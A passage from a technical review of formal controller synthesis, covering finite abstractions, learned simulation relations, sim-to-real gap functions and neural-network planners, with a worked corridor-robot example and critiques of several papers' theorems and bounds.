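The source car used a controller that avoids an unsafe region, and the single pendulum used one that keeps it upright. Plots compare the outputs of source and target, over 1,000 steps for the car. Each run illustrates the transfer of only one controller, so the claim that any controller transfers depends on the proof.

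The sample counts are too small for that proof. In the vehicle study, a grid with the stated spacing over all pairs of states within ε would have about 4 × 10²¹ points. In the pendulum study, it would have about 800 million, more than 500 times the reported number. Nadali and colleagues list as a limitation that the sample count grows exponentially with dimension. With fewer samples, large areas are further than e/2 from any grid point, and the Lipschitz argument does not cover them.

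### A score that would have to keep rising

The persistence condition causes a more basic problem, because V can never exceed 1. In the vehicle study η is 0.3, so whenever V is at least 0.8 at a grid pair, the condition requires V to be at least 1.1 at the next pair. The condition could hold only if V were below 0.8 at every grid pair, but then the relation would be empty and no controller would transfer.

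A smaller η does not help. Take the grid pair with the highest score, V*, and suppose it belongs to the relation.

1. By the persistence condition, the next pair scores at least V* + η.
2. By the output condition, the next outputs are less than ε apart, so the next pair lies within e/2 of some grid pair.
3. That grid pair scores at most V*, because V* is the highest score on the grid.
4. The score changes by at most L_V·e/2 over this distance, so the next pair scores at most V* + L_V·e/2.

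The first and last steps contradict each other whenever L_V·e/2 is less than η, and the validity condition requires L_V·e/2 to be less than or equal to η. In the pendulum study, the reported constants give L_V·e/2 = 13.3 × 0.0075 = 0.09975, just below η = 0.1. In the vehicle study, L_V·e/2 is 0.023, far below η = 0.3. The theorem's conditions therefore cannot all hold in either study, so training cannot have ended by meeting them as published.

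The theorem can be repaired by requiring only that the next pair score far enough above 0.5 to cover the distance to the grid. With the reported constants, a score of about 0.53 would be enough for the vehicle and 0.62 for the pendulum. Training already pushes the scores of next pairs towards 1, so a network could meet this weaker condition. The paper does not report whether its networks do, and the repair would not supply the missing samples.

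The reported interface for the pendulum raises another doubt. Its Lipschitz constant is 0.0517, so changing the source's input from −1 to +1 changes the target's input by at most 0.103. Starting upright and at rest, the source's angular velocities under these two inputs differ by 0.182 after one step, while the target's can differ by at most 0.031. For at least one of the inputs, the target's velocity must therefore differ from the source's by at least 0.075, which exceeds the ε of 0.05. Unless the constant is a misprint, this interface cannot keep the target within ε of the source under every controller, even for one step.

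### The version with random disturbances

Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani (2025), in *Stochastic Neural Simulation Relations for Control Transfer*, extend the method to systems with random disturbances. V is a nonnegative simulation function instead of a classifier, and a low value means that the outputs are close. If the average value of V after a step is never higher than its value before the step, the starting value limits the probability that the outputs ever move further apart than a chosen distance.

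The new training condition requires V to fall on average by at least η + δ at every grid pair, where η and δ are positive margins. This is impossible at the grid pair where V is lowest, so the earlier problem recurs at the other end of the scale. Every possible next pair from there is within e/2 of a grid pair whose value is no lower, so V can fall by at most L_V·e/2. A validity condition again requires L_V·e/2 to be at most η, which is less than η + δ. In each of the three studies that come with a guarantee, the required fall is more than 12 times the largest fall the reported constants allow.

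Allowing V to rise slightly on average would remove the contradiction, but the bound would then weaken with every step. It could therefore cover only runs of limited length, whereas the published theorem covers runs of any length.

The tests went well. Nadali and colleagues ran each transferred controller 10,000 times and counted the runs in which the outputs differed by more than a set limit.

| Source and target | Training time | Error limit | Stated minimum probability of staying within it | Runs that exceeded it |
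|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 1 to 2 state variables | 4 minutes | 0.1 | 94.67% | 3 |
| Vehicle, 3 to 5 state variables | 120 minutes | 1 | 92.87% | 52 |
| Single to double pendulum | 150 minutes | 0.1 | 85.67% | 867 |

All three results are consistent with the stated probabilities. They are evidence that the trained interfaces work with the tested controllers, but each study used a single source controller, so there is little evidence that the interfaces would work with a controller for another task. The error limit of 1 is also large for the source car's map, which measures 10 by 10. Allowing for an error of that size would close every gap up to 2 wide.

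The vehicle with five state variables shows why engineers want such a method. Nadali and colleagues designed the source controller with SCOTS, a program that builds a finite abstraction and searches it for a controller. SCOTS could handle the source car but not the five-variable target, which has too many dimensions. Nadali and colleagues did the same for a ship with six state variables, using a source model with three, but they offer no guarantee for the ship because the grid would need too many samples.

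### Measuring the gap to a simulator

A learned interface tries to keep the robot close to the model. An engineer can instead measure how far the model's prediction is from the robot's next state, and treat the difference as a disturbance. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, do this for a simple model f and a detailed simulator f̂. They look for a gap function γ such that, for every state x and input u,

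|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u),

with a separate bound for each state variable. The simulator's next state then always lies in the set

f(x, u) + [−γ(x, u), γ(x, u)].

This is a transition map like the one used for the corridor, except that the disturbance bound can vary from place to place. A robot might deviate by 5 centimetres on carpet and 20 on tiles. The engineer can build an abstraction from these sets and search it for a controller, as before. The controller reads the robot's actual state at every step, so errors do not accumulate and the model does not have to run alongside the robot.

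An earlier method built γ from formulas chosen in advance, and the bound could be much too large if the formulas did not suit the system. Sangeerth and Jagtap instead represent γ by a neural network trained on a grid of states and inputs. They add a margin, calculated from Lipschitz constants, to cover the states and inputs between the grid points.

The first test of the method used a robot with Mecanum wheels, which let it move sideways as well as forwards. The robot had to reach a target and avoid obstacles in a 3-by-3 area. A controller designed for the simple model alone drove the simulated robot into an obstacle. A new controller that included the gap function completed the task. In a second test, a pendulum had to stay within a range of angles, and again only the controller that allowed for the gap succeeded.

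The allowance for unseen points can be larger than the gap. For the Mecanum robot, the largest value of the trained network was 0.11 in one direction, while the reported constants give an allowance of about 0.2. The robot can move at most 0.3 per step, so where the network's value is near its maximum, the total bound is about as large as the longest step and does not guarantee any progress in that direction. A finer grid would reduce the allowance, but collecting the data and training the network already took a day and a half.

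This method also assumes that the simulator always gives the same result for the same state and input, but many simulators add random noise to sensors and motors. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller from the earlier method with fixed formulas on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. Of 1,000 runs from the same starting state, 44 ended in a collision.

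Their new gap function bounds the distance between the model's prediction and the simulator's average next state. To estimate the average, they run the simulator repeatedly from each sampled state with each input. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity is far from its mean, gives the number of repeats needed. For example, if the standard deviation is 1 centimetre, 100 repeats give at least a 99% chance of estimating one average to within 1 centimetre. A claim about all the sampled states and inputs at once needs more repeats, because any of the estimates could be wrong. A single step can land further from the prediction than the average does, so a guarantee for individual runs must also allow for the spread. These guarantees have some probability of failure, unlike the ones for the corridor.

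A gap function, like the corridor table, can serve a new task if the robot stays within the states and inputs that the samples covered. A heavier load or a different floor requires new measurements. Both studies measure the gap between a model and a simulator rather than a physical robot. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality, and their bound does not cover any remaining difference. To include it, an engineer would have to collect data from the robot itself, which takes far longer than running a simulator and may involve the collisions that the controller is meant to prevent.

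## How coarse abstractions lose solutions

With an approximate relation, an engineer who knows ε can tell from a map which gaps will close. An exact relation has no ε, but dividing the state space into cells still loses solutions, and this loss is harder to predict. Larger cells contain more positions, so the table must include more spurious transitions, which are moves that no real run makes. Meng and Liu (2023), in *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Control Synthesis of Stochastic Systems*, describe such transitions as difficult to quantify for systems with random disturbances. The corridor is simple enough that we can calculate their effect exactly.

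### One input for a whole cell

Suppose the robot has to stay between 3.0 and 4.5 metres forever. This stretch consists of cells 7, 8 and 9 of the half-metre table, so stating the task in cells costs nothing. The real robot can stay there by using +1 below 3.2 metres, −1 above 4.3 metres and 0 in between. Yet the search on the table finds no controller:

1. In cell 7, the input 0 may lead to cell 6, +1 may lead to cell 10, and −1 leaves the stretch at once. The computer removes cell 7.
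2. For the same reasons in mirror image, it removes cell 9.
3. Only cell 8 is left, and every input there could lead out of it.

Input 0 is unsafe only in the part of cell 7 below 3.2 metres, and input +1 is unsafe only in the part above 3.3 metres. Every position in the cell has a safe input, but no single input is safe for the whole cell. The table lists the outcomes from all positions in a cell together, as if an opponent could move the robot to the worst place in its cell before each step. A controller designed for the table has to guard against this opponent as well as the real disturbance.

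The effect is stronger in systems whose dynamics drive neighbouring states apart. If distances double at each step, positions half a metre apart are a metre apart after one step, even without a disturbance. Calbert notes that computing the reachable sets precisely does not prevent this as long as the controller uses one input per cell. Faster, rougher calculations of these sets add further transitions.

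Coarse cells can also block a route in two ways, which Calbert illustrates with obstacles on a plane at three grid sizes. On the coarsest grid, the rounded obstacles divide the plane into separate regions. On the middle grid a passage appears, but uncertain moves may still prevent any controller from guaranteeing a crossing. Only the finest grid gives a safe route.

### The price of cell width in the corridor

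The robot can stay in a stretch forever only if the stretch is at least 1.4 metres long, and 1.4 metres is enough. A robot less than 0.2 metres from the left end cannot safely use 0, so it has to use +1, which may carry it 1.2 metres, and 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4. In general, the stretch must be at least 1 metre plus twice the largest disturbance.

The table below gives the shortest stretch that each cell width can certify, assuming the stretch begins at a cell boundary away from the ends of the corridor. The room measures 10 metres in each of three directions. The last column shows how large the disturbance w can get, in either direction, before a table built for 0.2 metres omits a possible move.

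| Cell width | Shortest certified stretch | Cells in the corridor | Cells in the room | Table remains valid for w up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 1.4 m | 50 | 125,000 | 0.2 m |
| 0.5 m | 2 m | 20 | 8,000 | 0.5 m |
| 1 m | 3 m | 10 | 1,000 | 1 m |
| 2 m | 4 m | 5 | 125 | 1 m |

With cells of 0.2 metres, the stretch has seven cells. The input +1 leads from the first cell to the fifth, sixth or seventh, and −1 leads from the last cell to the first, second or third. The input 0 is safe in the five cells between. With cells of 2 metres, the stretch has two cells. The robot uses +1 in the left cell and −1 in the right cell, and after either input it is still in one of these two cells.

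A new task will rarely begin at a cell boundary. To guarantee enough whole cells wherever it starts, the stretch has to be one cell longer, which makes it 1.6, 2.5, 4 or 6 metres.

Small cells require much more computation as dimensions are added. If a robot in the room can choose −1, 0 or +1 in each direction, it has 27 inputs. On the 0.2-metre grid, each input can lead from one cell to as many as 27 others, so the table has about 91 million entries. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* states that the computation needed to build an abstraction with cell width η and n state variables grows as (1/η)ⁿ. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 8 for three variables and by 64 for six.

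### Coarse cells tolerate more disturbance

The extra transitions also have a benefit, which is that the table stays correct under larger disturbances. Under +1, the half-metre table lists cells 8, 9 and 10 as successors of cell 7, and these three cells cover 3.5 to 5.0 metres. On the normal floor the robot lands between 3.8 and 4.7 metres. If the disturbance grows to 0.5 metres, the robot lands between 3.5 and 5.0 metres, which the listed cells still cover.

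On ice, w can reach 1 metre in either direction, which invalidates the half-metre table but not the table with 1-metre cells. A controller that uses the coarser table to keep the robot within a 3-metre stretch therefore keeps its guarantee on ice without any new calculation. The real robot cannot stay within a shorter stretch on ice, so the coarser table requires more room than necessary on the normal floor but only the minimum on ice, the worst floor it covers. The same is true of the half-metre table, whose worst case is a disturbance of 0.5 metres. Cells of 2 metres require a longer stretch than cells of 1 metre and cover no larger disturbance, so their only advantage is that there are fewer of them.

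This tolerance helps only with tasks that can still be solved using the coarse table. Every cell of 1 or 2 metres is one of its own successors under every input, so the table cannot guarantee that the robot ever reaches another cell. These self-loops are spurious on the normal floor but real on ice.

Wider cells also do not always tolerate more disturbance. Cells of 0.4 metres tolerate no more than 0.2 metres of disturbance, because the positions reachable under +1 already fill exactly two cells. An engineer who expects ice does better to include it in the model. A table with 0.2-metre cells built for disturbances of up to 1 metre also certifies a 3-metre stretch. The engineer can keep the original table for the normal floor, where it certifies 1.4 metres, and switch to the new one when the floor changes. This takes more cells and works only if somebody foresees the ice or notices it in time.

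### What finer cells guarantee

Splitting cells never loses a solution if every new cell lies inside an old one and the time step and inputs stay the same. Each smaller cell can use the input that the coarse controller chose for the old cell containing it. From the smaller cell, the robot can reach only places that were reachable from the larger one, so the old proof still works. This argument requires that the reachable set computed for a smaller cell always lies inside the one computed for the larger cell. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* states this assumption explicitly and notes that many numerical methods satisfy it.

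The guarantee does not cover a finer grid whose lines fall in different places. Cells of 0.4 metres certify a stretch of 1.6 metres, while cells of a third of a metre certify only 1.67, because their boundaries fit the robot's steps less well. An engineer who tries several grids should therefore keep the old boundaries each time, for example by halving the cells, so that each attempt is at least as good as the last.

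Even so, repeated splitting might never find a controller that exists. Most methods are sound, so any controller they return is correct, but they are not complete, so they can fail to find one that exists. Liu (2018), in *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis*, proved a weaker form of completeness for discrete-time systems. For any two disturbance bounds δ₁ < δ₂, there is a finite abstraction that yields a controller meeting the specification under disturbances up to δ₁ whenever some controller can meet it under disturbances up to δ₂. The result also requires a small margin at the edges of the regions in the specification.

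If the computer finds no controller on such an abstraction, then no controller can withstand disturbances up to δ₂ and keep the margin. With an ordinary abstraction, a failed search shows only that the model has no controller.

Liu's proof also gives a sufficient cell width η:

δ₁ + L(η + μ) + η + e ≤ δ₂.

Here μ is the spacing between the abstraction's inputs, e is the numerical error in the reachable sets, and L is a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. One η on the left accounts for rounding the next position outwards to whole cells. The other, multiplied by L, accounts for the different positions within the current cell.

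In the corridor, L is 1, the robot has only three inputs, and the reachable sets are exact, so the condition becomes 0.2 + 2η ≤ δ₂. In a 1.5-metre stretch, the robot could withstand disturbances of up to 0.25 metres, so the formula guarantees success with cells 2.5 centimetres wide. The corridor would need 400 of them, although cells ten times as wide are enough if the stretch begins at a cell boundary. For a 1.4-metre stretch, the theorem gives no guarantee at any cell width, because the robot has no slack. The 0.2-metre table succeeds there only because its boundaries happen to match the steps and the disturbance.

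In Liu's construction, the abstraction depends on the disturbance bounds and the margin, not on the temporal formula. One sufficiently fine abstraction is therefore enough for every LTL task that the robot could perform with that margin, including tasks nobody has thought of yet, but its size is a problem.

Liu's own example shows how severe this difficulty is. A vehicle with three state variables must drive round obstacles to a goal. With cells of width 0.2 and no disturbance, the abstraction has 12,880 states and about 3 million transitions, and the whole computation takes 16 seconds. With cells of width 0.05 and a disturbance of 0.05, the abstraction has 782,691 states and 1.7 billion transitions, and the computation takes about 77 minutes. The smaller cells cause almost all of the growth in states, but the disturbance adds to the number of transitions. The controller from the finer abstraction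 failed in a simulation with a disturbance of 0.15, three times the bound.

Liu's *Closing the Gap between Discrete Abstractions and Continuous Control* extends the result to systems that move continuously between control steps. The regions then need an extra margin of half the distance the system can cover in one step, because the system is never farther than that from its position at the nearest step. If the time step may be arbitrarily short, however, no general procedure can decide whether a controller exists, because even a system with one state variable can imitate any computer program.

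The same paper shows that slack need not be assumed if the system can be steered well enough. The undisturbed system must have a path that meets the specification with some margin, and it must be able to travel between any two points near that path without leaving the neighbourhood. A fine enough abstraction then always yields a controller that withstands some disturbance. Meng and Liu prove a similar result for random disturbances. For any chosen precision, there is an abstraction that can be used to decide whether a controller can meet the specification with the required probability. In all of these theorems, the abstraction may still be large.

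### Splitting cells only where it helps

Splitting just two cells, cell 7 at 3.2 metres and cell 9 at 4.3 metres, makes the failed task between 3.0 and 4.5 metres solvable. The robot then uses +1 in the first of the five resulting cells, −1 in the last and 0 in the three between. The corridor now has 22 cells instead of 20, whereas a uniform grid of quarter-metre cells would have 40.

A computer can find such splits by identifying the cells that made the search fail, dividing them and searching again. Another approach is to plan a path with a very simple model of the robot and divide the cells along that path. Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues warn in *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (2018) that this may take many rounds, since the simple model ignores the robot's real dynamics.

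Their own method uses several grids, or layers, over the same space. Each layer has cells twice as wide and a time step twice as long as the next finer layer. The longer step helps prevent the self-loops that make the 1-metre cells useless for reaching a goal. In the corridor, two consecutive +1 steps always take the robot out of a 1-metre cell. But the controller cannot react between the two steps, and the proof covers the robot's position only after the second. *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (2025) also adapts the time step.

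For a safety task, the lazy algorithm works in rounds:

1. It computes the transitions of the coarsest layer and finds the cells from which some input avoids the unsafe region for one step.
2. It passes the remaining cells to the next finer layer, computes transitions only there, and looks again for safe inputs.
3. After the finest layer, it discards whatever is still unsafe.
4. It treats the discarded places as unsafe too and starts again from the coarsest layer, until a round changes nothing.

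An earlier algorithm by the same group finished the coarsest layer before starting the next, so it could use large cells only if the controller could keep the system among them forever. The new algorithm can also use a large cell from which the system moves into small, safe ones. In a test with a system that circles a point while the controller adjusts the radius, the new algorithm covered almost the whole safe region with the largest cells and ran twice as fast.

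Hsu and colleagues also tested the lazy algorithm on a voltage converter with two state variables. Covering the safe region with the finest layer alone would take 640,000 cells. With six layers, the two coarsest covered most of the region, and the sixth, the coarsest, would need only 625 cells to cover all of it. The lazy algorithm was much faster than both the earlier algorithm and SCOTS when it used many layers. Adding layers stopped helping after the seventh, because an eighth was too coarse to contain any safe cells. For the earlier algorithm, adding layers stopped helping at the fifth.

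When the robot must reach a target, *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* works backwards from the target with the largest cells until it can add no more. It then computes finer transitions only near the edge of the region found so far, extends the region by a few steps, and returns to the large cells. This lets it cross a narrow passage with small cells and continue with large ones on the other side.

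Both versions of the algorithm find a controller from every place where the finest layer alone would have given one, but they can still miss solutions that need even smaller cells. As with Calbert's task-specific algorithms, a new task may require transitions that the old one didn't need, and the computer then has to add them.

Several robots together are a harder problem, because a single table for all of them needs a state for every combination of their cells. For two robots in the room with 0.2-metre cells, the table would have more than 15 billion states. Salamati (2024), in *Formal Controller Synthesis for Dynamical Systems*, avoids such a table by first planning paths for all the robots while ignoring disturbances. An abstraction-based controller for each robot then keeps it close to its path under every allowed disturbance. If the planned paths leave too little room for these deviations,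 the method may miss a solution that other paths would have allowed.

### Compressing the table with a neural network

Storing a large transition table can be as difficult as computing it. *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2023) replaces the table with a neural network that takes a cell and an input and returns a box containing the successors. An ordinarily trained network makes mistakes, and one missing successor could invalidate the guarantee.

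Majumdar and colleagues can rule this out because the table is finite. They train the network on every entry, then compare its output with every entry and record the largest errors. Enlarging each box by these errors ensures that it contains all the original successors, so the feedback refinement relation between the robot and the original table extends to the compressed one. The larger boxes may add spurious transitions, so compression can lose solutions just as larger cells can.

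A second network stores the finished controller, with a short list of exceptions for the cells where the network would choose a wrong input. In the tests, the method reduced the memory needed for synthesis by a factor of 131,000 on average and 754,000 at most. At the average reduction, a one-terabyte table would shrink to about 8 megabytes. The memory needed to store the controller fell by a factor of about 7,000 on average and 32,000 at most, which matters for the small computers inside robots.

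The computer still has to produce the full table, store it on a hard drive and train the networks on it, so the method saves memory but requires more computation beforehand. For a new goal, an engineer can reuse the compressed table but not the compressed controller.

### Cells that a neural network chooses

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, in *Neural Abstractions*, use a network to decide where the cell boundaries should be. Their method checks the safety of systems that have no inputs left to choose, such as a robot that already has a controller. Let f(x) be the rate at which the system's state changes in state x, apart from a disturbance of at most δ. The method looks for a network N such that

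‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε − δ

for every x in the region of interest. The model then changes at the rate N(x) plus a disturbance of at most ε. This disturbance covers both the real one and the network's error, so the model can follow every run of the system. Here ε bounds the error in the rate of change, not the distance between two outputs.

Two programs alternate to find N. A learner trains the network on sampled states. A certifier, which works with formulas instead of samples, then searches the whole region for a state where the error is too large. If it finds one, the learner adds that state and others near it to the training data and continues training. If the certifier proves that no such state exists, the bound holds throughout the region. Because the certifier covers the states between samples directly, this method doesn't need the Lipschitz constant and dense grid that the learned relations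 in the previous section required.

The network uses rectified linear units, which output either zero or their input. It therefore divides the region into flat-sided cells, and N is linear within each cell. Training determines the shape of these cells, so they can follow the dynamics instead of a fixed grid. This fit matters because, according to Abate and colleagues, modern tools for such piecewise models rarely handle more than about a hundred cells.

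On standard test systems, the method performed about as well as Flow*, an established verification program. It also succeeded on systems that Flow* cannot handle, where the dynamics change too abruptly for any Lipschitz constant to exist. The method is sound but not complete. The network does not depend on the starting states or unsafe states, so an engineer can reuse it to check a new map, but a new controller changes f and requires a new network.

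### Searching fewer inputs

Another way to save work is to keep all the cells but consider fewer inputs in each. *NNSynth* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) trains a neural network to control the system, either from an expert's examples or by reinforcement learning. It evaluates the network at the centre of each cell and builds an abstraction containing only the suggested input and a few close to it. It then searches this smaller abstraction for the controller most likely to meet the specification.

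If the probability of success is too low, a network learns to imitate the best controller found so far, trains further on the expert's examples or the cost function, and suggests new inputs for the next abstraction. The final controller is a table with one input per cell. The network only guides the search, so a poor network can waste time or miss a solution without invalidating the final probabilistic guarantee. The method computes the transition probabilities from the centre of each cell and uses the cell width to bound the resulting error.

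In high-dimensional systems, NNSynth was more than 50 times as fast as the best existing tools, and in some cases more than 100 times. It is faster because it skips most combinations of cells and inputs, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Restricting the search to inputs near the network's outputs also makes the method conservative in a new way, because a task may need an input far from them. This is more likely when the task changes. The network learns from demonstrations or costs for one task, so its outputs may still direct the robot towards the old goal when it has to reach a new one.

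## Neural-network planners tied to an abstraction

In NNSynth, neural networks only suggest inputs, and the finished controller is a table. In Sun and Shoukry's later planner, the networks themselves steer the robot. Sun and Shoukry prove a theorem about how likely the robot is to succeed at tasks not used in training. They train a library of small networks in advance, and once the task is known, an abstraction determines which network steers in each cell.

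### A library of small networks

Sun and Shoukry divide the robot's states into cells and also divide up the possible controllers. Within a cell, a simple and useful kind of controller is affine, which means that the input is a fixed multiple of each state variable plus a constant. For the corridor robot, this is

u = kx + b.

The rule "go to cell 8" from an earlier section, u = 3.75 − x, is the affine controller with k = −1 and b = 3.75. If k and b can each vary within some range, the possible controllers fill a rectangle, which the engineer can cut into small boxes. Each box is a family of similar controllers, for example all those with k between −1.1 and −0.9 and b between 3.65 and 3.85.

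The library has one network for every combination of a cell and a family. Sun and Shoukry train each network with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, in a simulator of the nominal model. The reward at each step is

−w₁c(x, u) − w₂‖u − κ(x)‖,

where c is a cost such as energy, κ is the controller at the centre of the family, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The network therefore learns to save energy while staying close to κ. The reward contains no goal and no obstacle, so training can finish before anybody knows the task.

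The penalty for straying from κ does not ensure that a network stays within its family, so Sun and Shoukry project the network back into the family, changing its weights as little as possible. Their networks use rectified linear units, so each network divides the state space into flat-sided regions and is affine within each one. The projection must make the network's affine function belong to the family in every region that overlaps the cell.

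The projection changes only the last layer. The earlier layers determine the regions, so the regions stay fixed, and the slope and constant in each region depend linearly on the weights that change. Suitable weights can therefore be found with a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The program minimizes an upper bound on how much the projection changes the network's output anywhere in the cell.

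Listing the regions can take a long time for a large network, which is one reason to use small ones. The linear program can also have no solution. If all the hidden neurons output zero in some part of the cell, the network's output is constant there whatever the last layer's weights, so the network cannot belong to a family whose slopes are all close to −1. The theorem on the projection covers only networks for which the program has a solution, so an engineer would have to retrain the others.

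### Choosing the networks once the task is known

At runtime, once it has the task and an estimate of the nominal model's error, the planner selects networks in three steps:

1. It builds a table of transition probabilities. For each cell and family, it applies κ at the centre of the cell and calculates the probability that the next state lies in each of the other cells or in the same one.
2. It translates the formula into a finite automaton that records progress. For "reach the goal and avoid obstacles until then", three automaton states are enough: under way, arrived and collided.
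3. It works backwards from the last step, H, to find the best family for each cell and automaton state.

The third step is an example of dynamic programming. Let V_k(q, s) be the highest probability of success from cell q and automaton state s when H − k steps remain. At the last step, V_H is 1 if the robot has completed the task and 0 otherwise. For earlier steps, a completed task keeps the value 1, and in all other cases

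V_k(q, s) = max over P of Σ t̂(q′ | q, P) · V_{k+1}(q′, s′).

The sum runs over all possible next cells q′, t̂ is the probability from the table, and s′ is the automaton state after the robot enters q′. The planner stores the family P that gives the maximum. While the robot is moving, it only has to look up which network to use from its cell, its automaton state and the step number. The automaton state supplies the memory that a single network with only the robot's state as its input would lack.

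Sun and Shoukry illustrate the method with six cells and two families, which give 12 networks. The same 12 networks serve three tasks:

| Task | Goal | Deadline | Obstacle | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 6 | 3 steps | Cell 4 | Original |
| 2 | Cell 5 | 4 steps | Cell 3 | Same as for task 1 |
| 3 | Cell 5 | 3 steps | Cell 3 | Different, because the robot's dynamics differ |

For task 2, the planner keeps the transition table and repeats the dynamic programming. For task 3, it also needs a new table. It does not train any networks for either task. All transitions in this example have probability 1, so the computed probability of success is also 1.

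The new goals are achievable for the same reason that one corridor table works for goals at either end, and this reason has little to do with neural networks. The planner computes its table from κ, so κ could also steer the robot. Replacing every network with the κ of its family would leave the computed probability unchanged and remove one source of error. The networks can still reduce the cost, because each can choose the behaviour in its family that minimises it. Sun and Shoukry do not compare their planner with one that uses κ alone, so the size of this benefit is unclear.

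### How far the computed probability can be wrong

The table describes the robot only at the centre of each cell. In the corridor, the centre of cell 7 is at 3.25 metres, and from there the input +1 always leads to cell 9, so the table would give cell 9 a probability of 1. But from 3.0 metres, the same input takes the robot to between 3.8 and 4.2 metres. If all disturbances are equally likely, it ends up in cell 8 half the time.

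Such an abstraction can omit moves that the robot really makes, so no exact simulation relation links the two. The guarantee depends instead on a bound for the error. According to Theorem V.1, the robot's true probability of success differs from the computed one by at most

HZΔ,

where H is the number of steps, Z is the number of automaton states, and

Δ = max over cells i of (Λᵢη_q + BᵢLᵢη_q + √(m(n + 1)) · D · Bᵢη_P).

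Here η_q is the width of the cells, η_P is the width of the families, n and m are the numbers of state variables and inputs, and D is the largest distance of any state from the origin. Λᵢ and Bᵢ measure how quickly the distribution of the next state changes with the current state or the input. Lᵢ is a Lipschitz constant for the networks in cell i.

Each term covers one source of error. The robot may be away from the centre of its cell, the network may give a different input there than at the centre, and the network may differ from κ. The last difference can be large even for a family that looks narrow. At 3.25 metres, κ in the family described above gives an input of 0.5, but other members give inputs ranging from 0.075 to 0.925.

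The proof works backwards from the last step of the run, where the error is zero, and each earlier step adds at most ZΔ. An engineer can make the bound as small as desired by making both grids finer. A second theorem shows that, as the grids become finer, the planner's probability of success also approaches that of the best possible controller.

The bound is useful only if the grids are fine enough. For a run of 35 steps and an automaton with three states, HZ is 105, so an error of at most 0.05 requires Δ to be below about 0.0005. An automaton that also counts steps towards a deadline has more states, so Δ must be smaller still.

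The simulated robot in the experiments moves 0.3 metres per step, and Sun and Shoukry divided its heading into eight intervals of 45 degrees. A heading at the edge of an interval is 22.5 degrees from the centre, which puts the robot's next position about 12 centimetres from the predicted one. If the position also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the two distributions of next positions differ enough that Δ is at least 0.88 and HZΔ is more than 90. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the theorem gives no information here.

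With eight intervals, the random variation would need a standard deviation of almost 200 metres to bring Δ below 0.0005. With a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the engineer would need at least 15,000 heading intervals. The same grid would also have to divide the position finely.

The factor Z is unnecessary, because the proof adds up errors over all automaton states although each next position leads to only one of them. Without Z, the bound in this example is still about 31. The bound also gets worse as the robot becomes more precise. When there is little random variation, the distributions from two nearby positions hardly overlap, so they count as almost completely different in the theorem. By contrast, a smaller disturbance is never a disadvantage for the corridor table.

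Sun and Shoukry do not report the bound's value for any of their experiments. Their algorithm halves the cells and families until the computed probability reaches a required level p. The true probability is then at least p − HZΔ, but the algorithm stops without checking that HZΔ is small. The theorem therefore shows that a fine enough grid exists, but the evidence that the grids they used are fine enough comes from experiments. Sun and Shoukry acknowledge that the theorem assumes a correct model of the difference between the nominal and the real robot.

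### Experiments in simulation and on a small car

The simulated robot has three state variables, its two coordinates and its heading. An affine controller for it has four parameters, and Sun and Shoukry divided the possible controllers into 240 families, or about four intervals per parameter.

In the first study, the task was known in advance. Sun and Shoukry compared the planner with ordinary networks that learned to imitate an expert controller. The largest had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. From some starting states, the imitating networks steered the robot into obstacles, while the planner reached the goal safely. They had looked for starting states where imitation failed, so the study does not show how often it fails.

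The second study tested the planner in new workspaces. Training the whole library would have taken a long time, so Sun and Shoukry trained only the 658 networks that the planner needed in one workspace. Each had one hidden layer of six neurons and was trained for 800 episodes. Training and projecting them took 2,368 seconds. The planner then completed the task in five unseen workspaces with similar obstacles. It also completed the task from three starting points in a sixth unseen workspace, where the obstacles were arranged very differently.

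If the planner needs a network that is not in the library, it copies the most similar one, trains the copy for 80 episodes and projects it. On one of the new maps, the robot's path was 35 steps long and used 28 networks that were not in the library. Training them took 10.5 seconds, or less than 0.4 seconds each. A step lasts one second, so the robot could train them as it moved, but most of the networks that steered it on this map did not exist when it received the task.

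Sun and Shoukry also used a small car carrying a Raspberry Pi computer, with a motion-capture system to measure its position. They trained the networks only on a simple model of a car and used data from the real car only to estimate the model's error. When they removed part of an obstacle after the first lap, the planner reran its selection in 0.47 seconds and found a better route.

The last study with the car compared the planner with PEARL, a meta-reinforcement-learning method. PEARL trains a single controller on many tasks, along with a second network that summarizes trial runs of a new task in a few numbers, which the controller uses to adapt. The four training workspaces differed only in the positions of two obstacles along one axis. In the three unseen workspaces, the robot needed a route that could not be made by gradually bending a training route without crossing an obstacle.

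PEARL was safe in a training workspace after two trial runs. In the three unseen workspaces, its routes were still unsafe after 100 trial runs, while Sun and Shoukry's planner reached the goal every time. However, the planner received a map showing the obstacles, whereas PEARL had to infer the task from its trials. The result shows how much a map and a model help, but it does not show that small networks generalize better than large ones given the same information.

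### Ten dimensions with three cells per axis

To test larger systems, Sun and Shoukry increased the number of state variables from 2 to 10 and measured how long the planner took to build the transition table and select families.

| State variables | Cells | Building the table | Selecting families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 324 | 2.1 s | 1.8 s |
| 4 | 1,296 | 9.4 s | 10.4 s |
| 6 | 4,096 | 70.3 s | 62.9 s |
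| 8 | 16,384 | 311.2 s | 158.4 s |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,581.9 s | 441.7 s |

The times stay manageable because the grid becomes coarser as variables are added. With two variables there are 18 cells per axis, and with ten there are three, for a total of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cells. Keeping 18 cells per axis would require about 3.6 trillion. Three cells per axis are far too few for the error bound to be informative, so the table measures how computing time grows but not how large a system the guarantee can cover.

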